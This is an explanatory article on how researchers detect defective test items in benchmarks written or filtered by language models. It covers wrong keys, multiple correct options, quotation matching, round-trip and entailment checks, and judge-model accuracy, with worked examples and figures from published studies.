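# Quality control for test questions written or filtered by language models

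## What can be wrong with a test item written by a language model?

A benchmark is a collection of test items that researchers use to compare language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each item pairs a question with a recorded answer, and in the simplest case a model's score is the share of items on which its response matches that answer. Researchers used to write these items themselves, pay crowdworkers to write them, or copy them from school and professional exams. Now they often have a language model write them, since it can produce thousands of questions cheaply. Quality control means finding the bad items before anyone relies on the scores.

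Many benchmarks now contain material generated by language models. Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, used a language model to sort 14,767 papers that introduced or updated a benchmark between January 2022 and August 2026. Model-generated material appeared in 15.6% of the 2022 papers and 49.5% of the 2024 ones. The share has since stayed near half, at 53.1% in the first eight months of 2025 and 51.3% in the same months of 2026. These figures are rough because Wang did not measure how accurate the labels were on this point, and the label covers any contribution by a model, however small. In an earlier count, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts read 445 benchmark papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and 31.2% of the benchmarks contained items that a language model had generated. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026),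 in *BenchMarker*, surveyed 39 multiple-choice datasets and found that 23% reported no quality control.

### From source text to released test

A multiple-choice item has a question, a list of options, and a key, which is the option that counts as correct. The wrong options are called distractors. An open-ended item has only a question and a key. Many model-written items also come with a source, which is the reference text the model used to write the question and which should support the key. Some also come with an explanation of why the key is right. An item is valid if it is clear, test-takers can answer it from what the test provides or expects them to know, and its key is correct. The defect rate of a set is the share of its items that are invalid.

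PubHealthBench, a test of knowledge about British public health guidance, shows the usual order of work. For *Healthy LLMs?*, Harris, Grayson and colleagues (2025) collected 1,150 government documents, cut them into 20,488 sections, and kept the 7,946 that contained a recommendation and were not too long. A model wrote two questions for each section, each with one correct option and six distractors, which gave 15,666 usable candidates. A second model then served as a filter, an automatic step that keeps or discards items. It looked for errors and discarded about 8% of the candidates, leaving 14,440. The team then removed questions about withdrawn guidance, held some back, and chose 8,090 for release.

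People inspected the questions only after that, in an audit of a random sample of 800, and judged about 5.5% of the sample invalid. This kind of audit estimates how many questions are defective but doesn't remove the defective ones outside the sample. Nobody checked the other 7,290 questions, and at the same rate about 400 of them are also defective.

A model can act as a generator, which writes the items, a solver, which answers them without seeing the key, or a judge, which rates items or responses. In PubHealthBench, Llama-3.3-70B was the generator, an older Llama model judged the candidate items, and 24 models took the test as solvers. Llama-3.3-70B was also one of the 24, so its score may reflect self-bias, the advantage a model may have on a test that it wrote or graded. In Wang's collection, 22% of the papers used models both to generate material and to score, but the count doesn't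 show how often the same model did both.

### Five defective items and a sound one

Consider a short invented passage:

> The Skarrow ferry runs daily from April to October. The crossing takes 40 minutes. Adults pay £6 each way and children under 12 travel free. Passengers may bring bicycles on weekdays only.

A generator might write the following items from it, for solvers who will have the passage in front of them.

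| Defect | Question | Options | Key | What disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | What does an adult pay for a one-way crossing? | £4, £6, £8, £10 | £6 | Nothing |
| Wrong key | How long does the crossing take? | 20, 30, 40, 60 minutes | 30 minutes | Key and source |
| Two correct options | On which day may a passenger bring a bicycle? | Tuesday, Thursday, Saturday, Sunday | Tuesday | Question and key |
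| No correct option | What does a child of nine pay? | £2, £3, £4, £6 | £3 | Key and source |
| Not answerable from the passage | How many passengers can the ferry carry? | 50, 80, 120, 200 | 120 | Question and source |
| Answer given away | Children under 12 travel free. What does a child of nine pay? | Nothing, £2, £3, £6 | Nothing | Nothing |

A wrong key is the easiest fault to repair, since someone only has to mark a different option. That doesn't work for the child's fare question, because the correct answer is missing from the list. *From Model to Classroom* (2025) reports that this was the most common answerability problem reviewers found in model-written Portuguese reading questions. The text contained an answer to the question, but none of the options matched it.

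The bicycle item is harder to catch. The passage supports Tuesday, so a check that compares only the key with the source will pass the item, even though the question calls for one answer and Thursday is just as good. Most of the invalid questions in PubHealthBench had this flaw, and the instructions to the generator may explain why. Harris and colleagues asked for six distractors per question, all false yet plausible enough to challenge a public health expert. Writing distractors this close to the truth increases the risk that some of them are true.

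Some of the distractors that a model added to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam-style benchmark MMLU, are also correct answers. Balepur and colleagues found one in a question that asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The answer key says "zero", and the model had added the distractor "does not change". Using models as judges, they estimated that the share of items with more than one correct option rose from 10% in MMLU to 22% in MMLU-Pro.

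The question about the ferry's capacity is faulty even if the ferry does carry 120 people, because a solver can't work that out from the passage. A related fault is missing context. The generator is given the source, so it can easily write a question such as "What is the recommended dose?" without naming the disease or the patient. In a test like PubHealthBench, where solvers aren't given the source, such a question has no definite answer.

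An item that gives its answer away is defective because a solver can get it right without reading the passage. This is true even if the question, key and source agree completely, which makes the item valid by a strict reading of the definition. The method in *RARE* (Cho and Lee, 2026), which builds tests for document search systems, therefore discards any question that contains its own answer. The options can also give the answer away. In an example from Balepur and colleagues, the options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, and a solver who has not seen the question may pick the soda can merely because it is the only drink.

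Real question sets contain a mix of these faults. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) sorted the faults in MMLU, a benchmark written by people, into unclear questions, unclear options, no correct answer, several correct answers and wrong answer keys. Harris and colleagues based their own labels on that list. For *OenoBench*, a test of wine knowledge, Khudov (2026) ran nine automatic checks on 3,670 model-written and template-based questions and dropped 341. Sixteen model configurations then took the test, and all sixteen failed the same 97 questions. On inspection, 54 of those were defective, with wrong answer keys, duplicate options or options that were all correct.

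### When the source is wrong

Suppose the ferry passage comes from last year's leaflet and the adult fare has since gone up to £7. The sound item in the table is then wrong, even though its three parts still agree. Comparing the parts with one another cannot reveal the error, so someone has to check the passage against the current fare.

Answers can become outdated wherever facts change. Nearly a third of the PubHealthBench questions are based on documents that the government at least partly revised during 2024, and withdrawn guidance was removed to guard against this problem. Errors can also enter while a team is collecting its sources. Khudov links every fact to a web address, which lets readers see where a statement came from but doesn't make it true. Early versions of the collecting software mixed up wine regions because of the way they queried a database.

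Human audits may deliberately leave the source facts unchecked. For *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how models cope with misleading context, two annotators checked each of 150 items and both approved 149 of them. They were told to assume that the source facts were correct, so their approval is good evidence that the items follow the intended design but doesn't show whether the facts are right.

### Flag precision and flag recall

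Two ratios describe how well a filter flags defective items. Flag precision is the share of flagged items that are defective. Flag recall, which some papers call sensitivity, is the share of all defective items that the filter flags.

In a hypothetical set of 100 items, 10 are defective. A filter flags 12 items, of which 6 are defective. Its precision is 6/12, or 50%, and its recall is 6/10, or 60%. Deleting the flagged items removes 6 good items along with the 6 defective ones. Of the 88 items left, 4 are defective, so the defect rate falls from 10% to about 4.5%.

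Throwing out good questions does little harm when a model writes them, because the model can always write more. Harris and colleagues accept low precision in return for high recall for this reason, and Cho and Lee likewise argue that it is better to lose valid questions than to keep flawed ones. Eight researchers checked 240 of Cho and Lee's questions and found that the filter had flagged 61 bad questions and 59 good ones, and had missed 12 bad ones, for a precision of 50.8% and a recall of 83.6%.

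A recall figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the sample was drawn. This sample contained 120 flagged and 120 unflagged questions, and 12 of the unflagged ones were bad. If the filter flagged only one question in ten, and the share of bad questions in each group stayed the same, then in every 1,000 questions it would catch about 51 bad ones and miss 90, a recall of 36%.

Precision drops when defects are rare. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) tested several automatic signals on 373 MMLU questions, 9 of which experts had marked as flawed. One combination of signals flagged 11 questions, including 4 of the 9 flawed ones, for a precision of 36% and a recall of 44%. Picking questions at random would have hit a flawed one about 2% of the time. The flags therefore help decide which questions a person should review first, but they missed more than half of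 the flawed ones. With only 9 flawed questions in the sample, both percentages are rough estimates.

Both ratios also depend on who decides what counts as a defect. One of Khudov's checks asked a panel of three models whether each wine question could be answered without its source. In a sample of 50 questions, the panel flagged about 83% as answerable, but a human could answer only about 12% of the sample. If the human is the standard, the flag's precision is at most 12/83, or 14%. Khudov concludes that the models overestimate how much is general knowledge. That conclusion may be too strong, since the models that later took the test scored about 33 percentage points higher on the flagged questions than on the rest. The flag did identify questions that models can easily answer from memory, which is arguably what matters in a test for models.

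### Why a test tolerates fewer errors than training data

Language models also write much of the data used to train other models, and that data can contain a surprising number of errors without doing much harm. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a model write 48,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems, then trained some models only on solutions with correct final answers and others only on solutions with wrong ones. The models trained on wrong answers reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct answers. A wrong solution still consists mostly of ordinary step-by-step reasoning, which recurs across thousands of examples, while the mistakes vary. *Shape of Thought* (2025) points to earlier work in which neural networks learn consistent patterns before they fit the noise. Isolated miscalculations do little damage, but logical errors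 that spoil every later step do a lot.

Wrong answers in the key can also harm a model trained against it. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem and receives a reward if its final answer matches the recorded one. Some researchers had reported that this works almost as well when the recorded answers are wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that at least 16% of the answers labeled wrong in the data behind that claim were right. After those were removed, training on only wrong answers lowered accuracy by 8–10%. When a tenth of the answers were wrong, accuracy fell by about 1.5%.

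The answer key can be wrong. Scoring treats the key as correct, so a solver who gives the right answer loses the point, and one who makes the same mistake as the key gains it. A larger test reduces random error but does not correct for wrong keys. A solver with perfect knowledge scores 95% whether 5 keys in 100 are wrong or 50 in 1,000. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) drew attention to wrong test labels before language models wrote many tests. Researchers had studied wrong labels mainly in training sets and tended to assume that test labels were correct, but in ten widely used test sets an average of at least 3.3% were wrong.

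## How can one check that the answer follows from the source?

Developers use four automatic checks to test whether the key of a model-written item follows from its source text. In quotation matching, the generator quotes the words that support its key, and a program looks for them in the source. In a round-trip check, a solver reads the source and answers the question, and the item stays only if this answer matches the key. An entailment check turns the question and key into one statement, and a model judges whether the source implies it. In the fourth check, developers withhold the source and see whether solvers still get the answer.

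The table applies the four checks to the defective ferry items above.

| Defect | Quotation matching | Round-trip check | Entailment | Source withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong key (crossing takes 30 minutes) | Misses | Catches | Catches | Misses |
| Two correct options (Tuesday and Thursday) | Misses | May catch | Catches if it covers every option | Misses |
| No correct option (child pays £3) | Misses | Catches if the solver can reject all options | Catches | Misses |
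| Not answerable from the passage (capacity of 120) | May catch | Catches if the solver can decline to answer | Catches | Misses |
| Answer given away in the question | Misses | Misses | Misses | Catches |
| Outdated fare in the passage | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses, unless solvers know the new fare |

### Matching quotations

*YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues, 2025) describes a free tool that turns any collection of documents into a test. The tool cuts a document into chunks and gives a model one or more of them, along with a summary of the whole document. The model returns questions, answers, and word-for-word quotations supporting each answer. The tool's questions ranked eight models in the same order as MMLU did, but that is weak evidence that each answer is correct.

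Models don't always copy accurately, so a program then searches the chunk for each quotation. It uses fuzzy string matching, which gives credit for near matches, so that a stray comma doesn't sink a good item. The program compares the quotation *q* with every stretch *s* of the chunk and keeps the best score:

match(*q*) = the highest value of 2 × *L*(*q*, *s*) / (|*q*| + |*s*|)

Here |*q*| and |*s*| are lengths in characters, and *L* is the number of characters that the two share in the same order. A perfect copy scores 1. The score of an item with *n* quotations is their average:

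score = [match(*q*₁) + … + match(*q*ₙ)] / *n*

YourBench drops items that score 0.85 or less, and an item without quotations scores 0.

Since the formula compares characters, a wrong digit barely lowers the score. The ferry passage contains the words "The crossing takes 40 minutes" (29 characters). If the generator misquotes this as 30 minutes, 28 characters still match, and the score is 56/58, or 0.97. The paper's appendix also gives a stricter formula, in which *L* counts only the longest unbroken run of matching characters. That run is 19 characters long, so the score falls to 0.66 and the misquotation fails. Because scores are averaged, an item can also pass with an invented quotation. Three perfect quotations and an invented one that scores 0.45 have an average of 0.86, which is high enough to pass.

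A genuine quotation may also fail to support the key. One YourBench item concerns a committee hearing in Idaho on a bill to loosen daycare rules. A witness described how his baby nephew had died at a daycare, and the committee then passed the bill by five votes to four. The question asks how the death influenced the testimony. According to the key, the death moved the committee members and greatly strengthened the opposition. As evidence, the generator quoted the witness's account of how the mother learned of the death. The quotation is almost verbatim, so it scores close to 1, but it contains nothing about the committee's reaction. Human reviewers rejected the item.

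An item can also have a correct answer but the wrong supporting quotation. The key to another question, about how many children a woman had, was correctly given as four, but the generator quoted a nearby sentence about her positive outlook instead of the one that mentions the children. Reviewers rejected this item too, although the quotation does not affect solvers' scores.

Quotation matching therefore mostly catches invented quotations. No sentence in the ferry passage gives the ferry's capacity, so a generator that writes a question about it must either make up a quotation, which the program will probably catch, or quote something irrelevant, which will pass. The quotations still help human reviewers, who can see at once what the generator was relying on.

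### What people found in YourBench's questions

Shashidhar and colleagues had 20 trained annotators judge about 2,000 questions that had passed the filters, drawn from 26 generators. Three annotators rated each question, and the majority decided whether it was valid. On average, about 85% of the questions were valid.

Of the 26 generators, o3-mini did best at 96%, followed by Gemma 3 27B at 93%, while Qwen2.5 32B came eleventh at 81%. The overall average of 85% looks a little high, because it is possible only if the fifteen generators below Qwen2.5 32B also scored close to 81%. The individual scores are rough too. If the questions were split evenly, each generator would have about 77, which gives a score of 81% a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Despite its top score here, o3-mini scored lowest for variety, and Qwen2.5 32B scored highest.

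The annotators often disagreed. The team measured their agreement with a coefficient known as Gwet's AC1 and got 0.71, which it describes as substantial. The formula is

AC1 = (*P* − *E*) / (1 − *E*), with *E* = 2*v*(1 − *v*)

where *P* is how often two annotators agree, *E* is an allowance for chance, and *v* is the share of ratings that are "valid". If *v* was 0.85, then *E* was 0.255 and *P* was about 0.78. But two people who marked 85% of the questions valid at random would agree 75% of the time. If *v* was 0.81, the annotators agreed 80% of the time, against 69% for random marking. In both cases, about three questions in ten split the annotators two to one.

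It is also unclear how far the 85% reflects correct recorded answers as well as good questions. The written criteria required a question to be clear, sensible, and answerable from the chunk and summary alone, but they did not require the recorded answer to be correct. The annotators could see the answer and its quotations, and their comments show that they sometimes rejected items because of them. Other annotators may have followed the criteria as written and passed good questions whose recorded answers were wrong.

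### The round-trip check

Alberti, Andor and colleagues (2019), in *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency*, introduced the round-trip check to clean training data. Their method has four steps:

1. A model picks a short answer from a passage.
2. A second model writes a question for that answer.
3. A third model reads the passage and the question, and picks its own answer.
4. A program keeps the item if the two answers match.

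In one example, the passage mentions that Boston played in the first modern World Series in 1903. The first model picks "1903" as the answer, and the second writes a question about when the Red Sox first went to the World Series. The third model's answer to that question is also "1903", so the item stays.

A wrong key can pass only if the solver makes the same mistake, but this happened often in the 2019 study. The team inspected 90 items by hand and found that 39% of the 46 items the check kept were correct, compared with 16% of the 44 it discarded. The check improved the data, but most of the items it kept were still wrong.

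The check also discarded correct items. In the full run, it kept 30% of the items from one set of models and 40% of those from another. If the percentages from the hand inspection also applied to the full run, the check discarded between two-fifths and half of all the correct items.

In *Training Question Answering Models From Synthetic Data*, Puri, Spring and colleagues (2020) ran into the same problem with answers that people had chosen. They had a model write one question for each of 42,472 answers, and the round-trip check kept only 24,310 questions. Some of the discarded questions were surely bad, but the answers they were written for were good. The loss hurt one of the two models trained on the filtered data, lowering its accuracy from 79.0% to 76.5%, while the other gained 0.6 points. To fix this, they had the model write two questions for each answer and checked each one separately,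 which left 47,772 questions.

A valid question can fail this check because the solver is too weak to answer it. When Puri and colleagues switched from a solver with 345 million parameters to one with 1.2 billion, the number of questions kept rose from 34,341 to 47,772. They suggest that the larger model could answer more of the valid questions. Size can't fully explain the increase, since an older model about as small as the first kept 45,888. But a check that discards whatever its solver gets wrong will tend to remove hard questions along with faulty ones. Some developers remove easy questions on purpose. *pdfQA* (2026) dropped the 67.5% of error-free items that a small model could fully answer from the source.

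Developers now use general-purpose language models as the solver. *Delegation Intelligence in Deep Search* (2026) gives a model the question and the documents that should contain the answer, and rejects the question if the model's answer doesn't match the key. A failure could mean that the question is ambiguous, the key is wrong, or the documents lack the evidence, but the check doesn't show which. In *DR Pixel* (2026), a test built from research papers, this check was the last of eight filters, and 11% of the questions that reached it failed. An earlier filter removed far more by discarding questions that a curious reader of the paper's abstract would be unlikely to ask.

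The same model can both write and answer the questions, but this weakens the check, because a model that misreads a passage once may well misread it the same way again. A solver from a different model family is a better choice. In *Can LLMs Augment Low-Resource Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, Samuel, Aynaou and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write questions and then answer them again without seeing its earlier answers. They used the items that passed this check as training data. With one example in the prompt, filtering raised the trained model's accuracy on COVID-19 questions from 30.8% to 31.9%, but lowered it from 32.2% to 30.8% on a larger set about policy documents. These scores measure how useful the items were for training and give only indirect evidence of whether the answer keys are correct.

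An exact comparison of the solver's answer with the key rejects a good item if the key is "£6" and the solver writes "six pounds". A judge model can accept both, but it can also make mistakes. With multiple-choice items, the check can miss a second correct answer because the solver has to pick one option. In the bicycle question, for example, it may choose Tuesday, which matches the key, even though Thursday is equally good. Asking several times with the options in a different order makes the second answer more likely to appear.

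The round-trip check also misses questions that lack context. A solver given the right medical leaflet can answer "What is the recommended dose?" because the leaflet mentions only one drug. *PROMPTAGATOR* (Dai, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which generates questions to train document search systems, uses a version of the check that keeps a question only if a search model ranks its source passage first in the whole collection. This can catch questions that lack context, because a question about an unnamed drug would probably bring up the wrong leaflet.

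### Entailment

Natural language inference is the task of judging whether a text entails a statement, meaning that the statement must be true whenever the text is true. A model receives the source as the premise and the statement as the hypothesis, and classifies the hypothesis as implied by the premise, contradicted by it, or left open. The ferry item with the wrong key becomes "The crossing takes 30 minutes", which the passage contradicts. The capacity item becomes "The ferry can carry 120 passengers", which the passage leaves open. Both items fail because the passage implies neither statement.

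A developer can test the options marked wrong in the same way. For the bicycle item, the passage implies the statements for both Tuesday and Thursday, so the test shows that the item has two correct options. In PubHealthBench, where this was the most common defect, a full check would need seven judgments per question and would still miss any option marked wrong that is true but not mentioned in the source.

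Long answers contain several claims, which can be checked separately. In *MM-BizRAG* (2026), a paper on question answering over business documents, a model breaks each answer into statements and checks whether each one is consistent with the source, including any images.

A yes-or-no judgement of whether the source supports the answer is often too crude. Suppose the question is what an adult with a bicycle pays on a Tuesday, and the key is £6. The passage gives the adult fare and allows bicycles on weekdays, but it doesn't say whether a bicycle costs extra. *Towards Fine-Grained Citation Evaluation in Generated Text* (2024) points out that yes-or-no measures miss such cases, and distinguishes full, partial and no support. For test items, partial support should normally count as a failure, because the missing part may change the answer.

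The result also depends on how much text the judge sees. The sentence "Adults pay £6 each way" does not mention a ferry, so on its own it doesn't support a key about ferry fares. *CiteEval* (2025) identifies this lack of context as a weakness of entailment checks and compares statements with the full source instead. An entailment check added to YourBench should therefore give the judge the whole chunk as well as the quotation.

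A key can be true without following from the source, even when the full text is available. Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, had a model write questions from open textbooks and checked 120 of them by hand. One question was about the protective film on stainless steel. The textbook describes the film as an oxide layer that forms when chromium corrodes, and the key calls it "chromium oxide". The reviewers marked the key as wrong because it had changed the text, but a chemist would accept it because the film does consist largely of chromium oxide. A developer has to decide whether the text must support the key, as in a reading test, or whether the key only has to be true, as in a chemistry test.

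An entailment judge sees the key, whereas a round-trip solver has to find the answer independently. The judge has the easier task, so it should discard fewer hard items, though it is also more likely to accept a plausible but wrong key.

### Withholding the source

The checks above all miss questions that reveal their own answers. Developers can find these by asking solvers to answer without the source. *RECON* (2026), a test of how well AI agents remember and combine information from long case files, had three models try all 1,604 questions without the files, with the option to decline. It then removed the 190 questions (11.8%) that at least two models answered correctly.

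Other tests used different thresholds for discarding questions. *HeurekaBench* (2026), a test for AI research assistants, had two models try each multiple-choice question and discarded it only if both were right. *SagaScale* (2026), a test about full-length novels, removed a question if any model answered it correctly.

Luck makes a big difference to these rules when questions are multiple-choice. A solver that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, so two independent guessers would both be right on 6% of good questions. With three guessers, at least two would be right on 16%, and at least one on 58%. A rule that removes a question after a single correct answer therefore suits open-ended questions, where lucky guesses are rare. Letting solvers decline to answer, as *RECON* did, also helps.

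Solvers can answer correctly without the source because they remember the facts or because the question's wording helps them. Memory is a problem in a reading test, since a remembered answer doesn't measure reading. It isn't a problem in PubHealthBench, which is meant to measure what models know, so its solvers never see the source.

Khudov's *OenoBench* limits questions that a model can answer without the source, but does not remove them all. A model first tries each wine question below expert level without the source fact, and the generation software caps the share that the model can answer. The cap was 25% in early trials and later rose to 50%, because models had labelled far more questions as answerable from memory than a human had. Expert questions, the hardest level, skip this test on the assumption that nobody can answer them without the source. This assumption is doubtful, because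 strong models may well be able to answer some of them from memory.

The results also go out of date, so the check has to be repeated with each generation of models. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a test of answering questions from a large collection of documents, removed questions that leading models could answer from memory. Some models had memorized obscure financial statistics, such as average forward interest rates for one month in 1995. Before the work was published, newer models could already answer some of the remaining questions.

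A more basic fault is wording that can give away the answer even to a solver that knows nothing about the subject. To isolate this effect, researchers hide the question as well and show only the options. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) tried this with a simple program that looks at six features of an answer, including its length, negations and hedging words. On TruthfulQA, which pairs a true answer with a common misconception, the program labeled 68.9% of the answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

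Tests with model-written wrong answers can be much worse. The program, which only counts words, reached an AUC of 0.973 on HaluEval QA and 0.821 on the medical test MedHallu. AUC is the chance that the program ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. In HaluEval QA, the wrong answers average 11.2 words and the right ones 2.3, so length alone is nearly enough to tell them apart. A large model might also pick the right option from its knowledge of the world, but this program can't.

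Adding missing context can make questions too easy. Majurski and Matuszek told their generators to include in each question everything a solver would need to understand it. These questions were longer than human-written ones, and solvers tended to do better on the longest. On the test written by GPT-4.1-mini, every model scored close to 100%. The researchers suspect that the extra detail steers solvers toward the answer, although simpler questions could also explain the high scores.

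Developers can learn more by comparing results with and without the source. In *FDARxBench* (2026), a test about drug labels, models answer questions with no source, with the full label, and with only the one or two sections behind the question. This is meant to separate different skills, but it can also help find bad items. The answer key may be wrong if good solvers fail a question even when given the right section, and the question doesn't test reading if they can answer it without a source.

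### Does having the source make the generator reliable?

A model that could not answer a question in a test may still write a trustworthy key for it. Majurski and Matuszek argue that writing the item is easier than answering it, because the generator has the information in front of it and only needs to turn it into a question and answer, while the solver has to supply the information itself. They compare this to mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. For example, a model whose training data never mentioned the Skarrow ferry can still write a correct question about its fares from a source that lists them.

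Their hand check of 120 textbook questions gives some support. The key was correct for 111, an error rate of 7.5%, and the source fully supported 104. But gpt-oss-120b, which wrote the questions, had probably been trained on much of this material already. The YourBench study is a better test here because its documents all appeared after March 1, 2025, so the generators are unlikely to have been trained on them, but its criteria did not cover whether the key was right. A direct test would have the generator answer its own questions without the source, and then have people check the keys of those it got wrong. If these keys were as accurate as the rest, the argument would hold.

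The argument applies only to information that is in the source. In physics, 6 of the 20 questions were not fully supported by the textbook section, mostly because the generator had filled gaps from memory. All six answer keys were correct, but having the section did not guarantee that, because the generator could have made the same kind of error as any solver working from memory.

A generator can make reasoning errors even when the source contains all the facts. The one wrong physics key was for a question about a person bending forward against a wall. The source supported the question, but the generator worked out the forces incorrectly. A mathematics question asked for an equation with a certain property, but many equations had that property and the key gave only one. In the daycare item, the generator had an accurate account of the hearing but inferred an influence that the article did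 not report.

Questions that draw on several passages need more of this reasoning. Suppose a question asks what two adults and a nine-year-old child pay for a return ferry trip. According to the passage, adults pay £6 each way and the child travels free, so the answer is £24. A generator that leaves out the return journey will record £12, even though its quotations are accurate. The solver in a round-trip check will catch the mistake unless it makes the same one.

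YourBench makes this harder by choosing passages from a document at random and joining them. Two randomly chosen passages may be unrelated, and a generator that has to link them may invent a connection. Two of the three rejected items that Shashidhar and colleagues print as examples have this problem, though three examples are too few to show how common it is.

If the source itself is wrong, as with the outdated ferry fare, the generator will copy the error and the three checks that rely on the source will pass it. Withholding the source from the solvers might help reveal the error, because solvers that have learned the current fare will agree with one another and disagree with the key. This check depends entirely on what the models learned in training, as do the keys of BenchMaker, which generates questions without source texts.

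## How can an answer be checked when there is no source text?

Many test questions in mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge are written without a source text. A developer gives a model a topic, and the model writes the question, the options and the correct answer from what it learned in training. The developer can then ask models to check the result or, for some kinds of question, use a program to work out the answer.

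BenchMaker, described in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025), relies on models for all of this. It was designed to need only a short description of what to test, which for one set of questions was just the word "Algebra". The generator, usually GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, also checked its own items.

### One item's way through BenchMaker

The method has five steps:

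1. The generator drafts a question and looks for faults in it. If it finds one, it starts again.
2. It works out the answer and checks that in the same way.
3. It writes the wrong options, then checks the question, key and options together.
4. It answers the finished question several times, as a test-taker would, and takes the most common answer.
5. If that answer differs from the key, it compares the two lines of reasoning and decides which is right.

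For example, the generator might draft this question: "A ferry company has 5 deckhands and 4 engineers. How many crews include at least one engineer?" In step 1 it detects that the question doesn't give the crew size, so it starts again with a question about crews of three.

In step 2 the generator calculates that there are 4 ways to pick an engineer and 28 ways to pick two more people from the other eight, for a total of 4 × 28 = 112. This total is wrong because it counts a crew with two engineers twice and a crew with three engineers three times. But each line looks sensible, and the generator keeps the answer. In step 3 it adds 40, 74 and 84 as the other options.

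In step 4, the generator answers the question five times and gets 74, 74, 112, 74 and 40. The most common answer, 74, conflicts with the key. In step 5, the generator compares the arguments for the two answers. The argument for 74 subtracts the 10 crews that have only deckhands from the 84 possible crews. The generator detects that the other argument counts some crews more than once, so it changes the key to 74 and keeps the item.

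Yuan and colleagues also tried a simpler check, in which the model reviewed and then repaired each finished item. This helped a little in mathematics and hardly at all on questions like those in MMLU-Pro. They added the later steps because earlier research had found that models are poor at judging their own answers to hard questions but better at comparing two answers.

Having a model answer a question several times and taking the majority answer removes occasional mistakes, if the model usually gets the question right. If each of five independent attempts is 70% likely to be right, the majority is right 84% of the time. If each is only 40% likely to be right and all the wrong attempts agree, the majority is right 32% of the time. A model that misunderstands a topic will misunderstand it on most attempts, so the vote will confirm the wrong answer key.

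The vote is also weak evidence of whether the question is any good. One sample item in Yuan and colleagues' paper asks for the probability that a balcony on a building has an area above 8 square meters. It refers to a diagram that doesn't exist, and it gives a single formula that makes every balcony 14 square meters. The answer key, a probability of 1, is correct, and a solver will probably agree with it, but the question makes little sense.

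In a worse sample item, Mark wins an award and forgets to thank his sister Lily, who organized the event behind it, and the question is how she will most likely respond. In all four options she congratulates him and then complains that he overlooked her. The key is the third option, but nothing in the story favors it over the others. In step 5 the model may answer that a question has no correct option or several, but a question only reaches that step if the model's most common answer differs from the key.

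### How much the checks help

To measure the effect, Yuan and colleagues had a different model, Qwen-Plus, judge the items. It gave 1 if it agreed with the reasoning and the answer, 0.5 if the answer was right but the reasoning had mistakes, and 0 if the answer was wrong. They rescaled the results so that MATH, a set of competition problems written by people, scored 1. The table shows the results for mathematics as they added the parts of the method one by one. The third column gives the average error rate of 12 models on the hardest fifth of the items.

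| Version | Correctness score | Errors on hardest items | Minutes per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.665 | 63.5% | 0.17 |
| With measures for variety | 0.623 | 62.8% | 0.20 |
| With checks at each step | 0.924 | 55.7% | 0.23 |
| With repeated answers and comparison | 1.019 | 51.5% | 0.35 |
| Complete method, with measures for difficulty | 0.930 | 76.8% | 0.42 |

Most of the gain came from the checks at each step, which took almost no extra time. The repeated answers and the comparison added less and took longer. Models also did better on the hardest items once the checks were in place. Yuan and colleagues suspect that wrong answer keys had been lowering the models' scores. The generator may also have discarded some difficult drafts because it couldn't verify them.

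The score of 1.019 is for an intermediate version of the method. The complete method, which pushes the generator toward harder questions, scored 0.930 for mathematics, 1.020 for questions like those in MMLU-Pro, and 1.032 for everyday reasoning.

### The judge's dislike of long questions

These scores include a correction for bias in the judge. Yuan and colleagues had the judge rate problems from MATH, which they assumed were all correct, so any pattern in the ratings had to come from the judge. It gave lower ratings to harder problems, longer problems, and problems on which it wrote a longer analysis. When they held the length of the analysis constant, the effects of difficulty and problem length were no longer significant. They reason that hard problems tend to be long, long problems need a long analysis, and a longer analysis gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. GPT-4o mini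 showed the same pattern when used as the judge.

A generator that writes harder questions would therefore look less accurate than it is. The correction is a regression, which estimates the effect of length and removes it:

judge's score = β*ᵢ* + β*ₗ* × length of the judge's analysis + error

Here β*ᵢ* is the corrected score of generator *i*, and β*ₗ* is the change in score for each extra unit of length. Suppose that every 100 words of analysis lower the score by 0.04. Generator A averages 0.86 with analyses of 500 words, and generator B averages 0.92 with analyses of 300 words. If A's analyses were as short as B's, its score would be 0.86 + 0.08 = 0.94, which is higher than B's.

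The correction may be too large. A judge may also write a long analysis because it can't resolve a contradiction in the question, and the regression would then discount a real defect. The test on MATH couldn't reveal this, since it treated every problem as sound. The regression also corrects only averages, so a developer who uses the same judge as a filter will still lose good questions that are long and hard.

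### A score near 1 and a defect rate of 7.5%

Yuan and colleagues also checked 80 random items by hand. Three had the wrong key and three had no correct option, so 6 of the 80 (7.5%) were defective, though with a sample this small the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 15%. The judge flagged five items, three of which were defective, so its flag precision was 60% and its flag recall was 50%. Relying on the judge alone would have given a defect rate of 6.3%, which is close to 7.5% only because the judge's two false alarms nearly offset the three defects it missed.

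How can the score be close to 1 if one item in 13 is defective? One reason is that the judge overlooks so much. If it gives flagged items 0 and all others 1, its average score for a set is

average = 1 − *rK* − *f*(1 − *K*)

where *K* is the defect rate, *r* is the judge's recall, and *f* is the share of sound items that it wrongly flags. In the hand-checked sample, *K* was 7.5%, *r* was 50%, and *f* was 2 in 74, or 2.7%, which gives an average of 0.94. The same judge would give a flawless set 0.97. A defect rate of 7.5% thus costs only about 0.04 points, and a small difference in how the judge treats the two sets can hide it.

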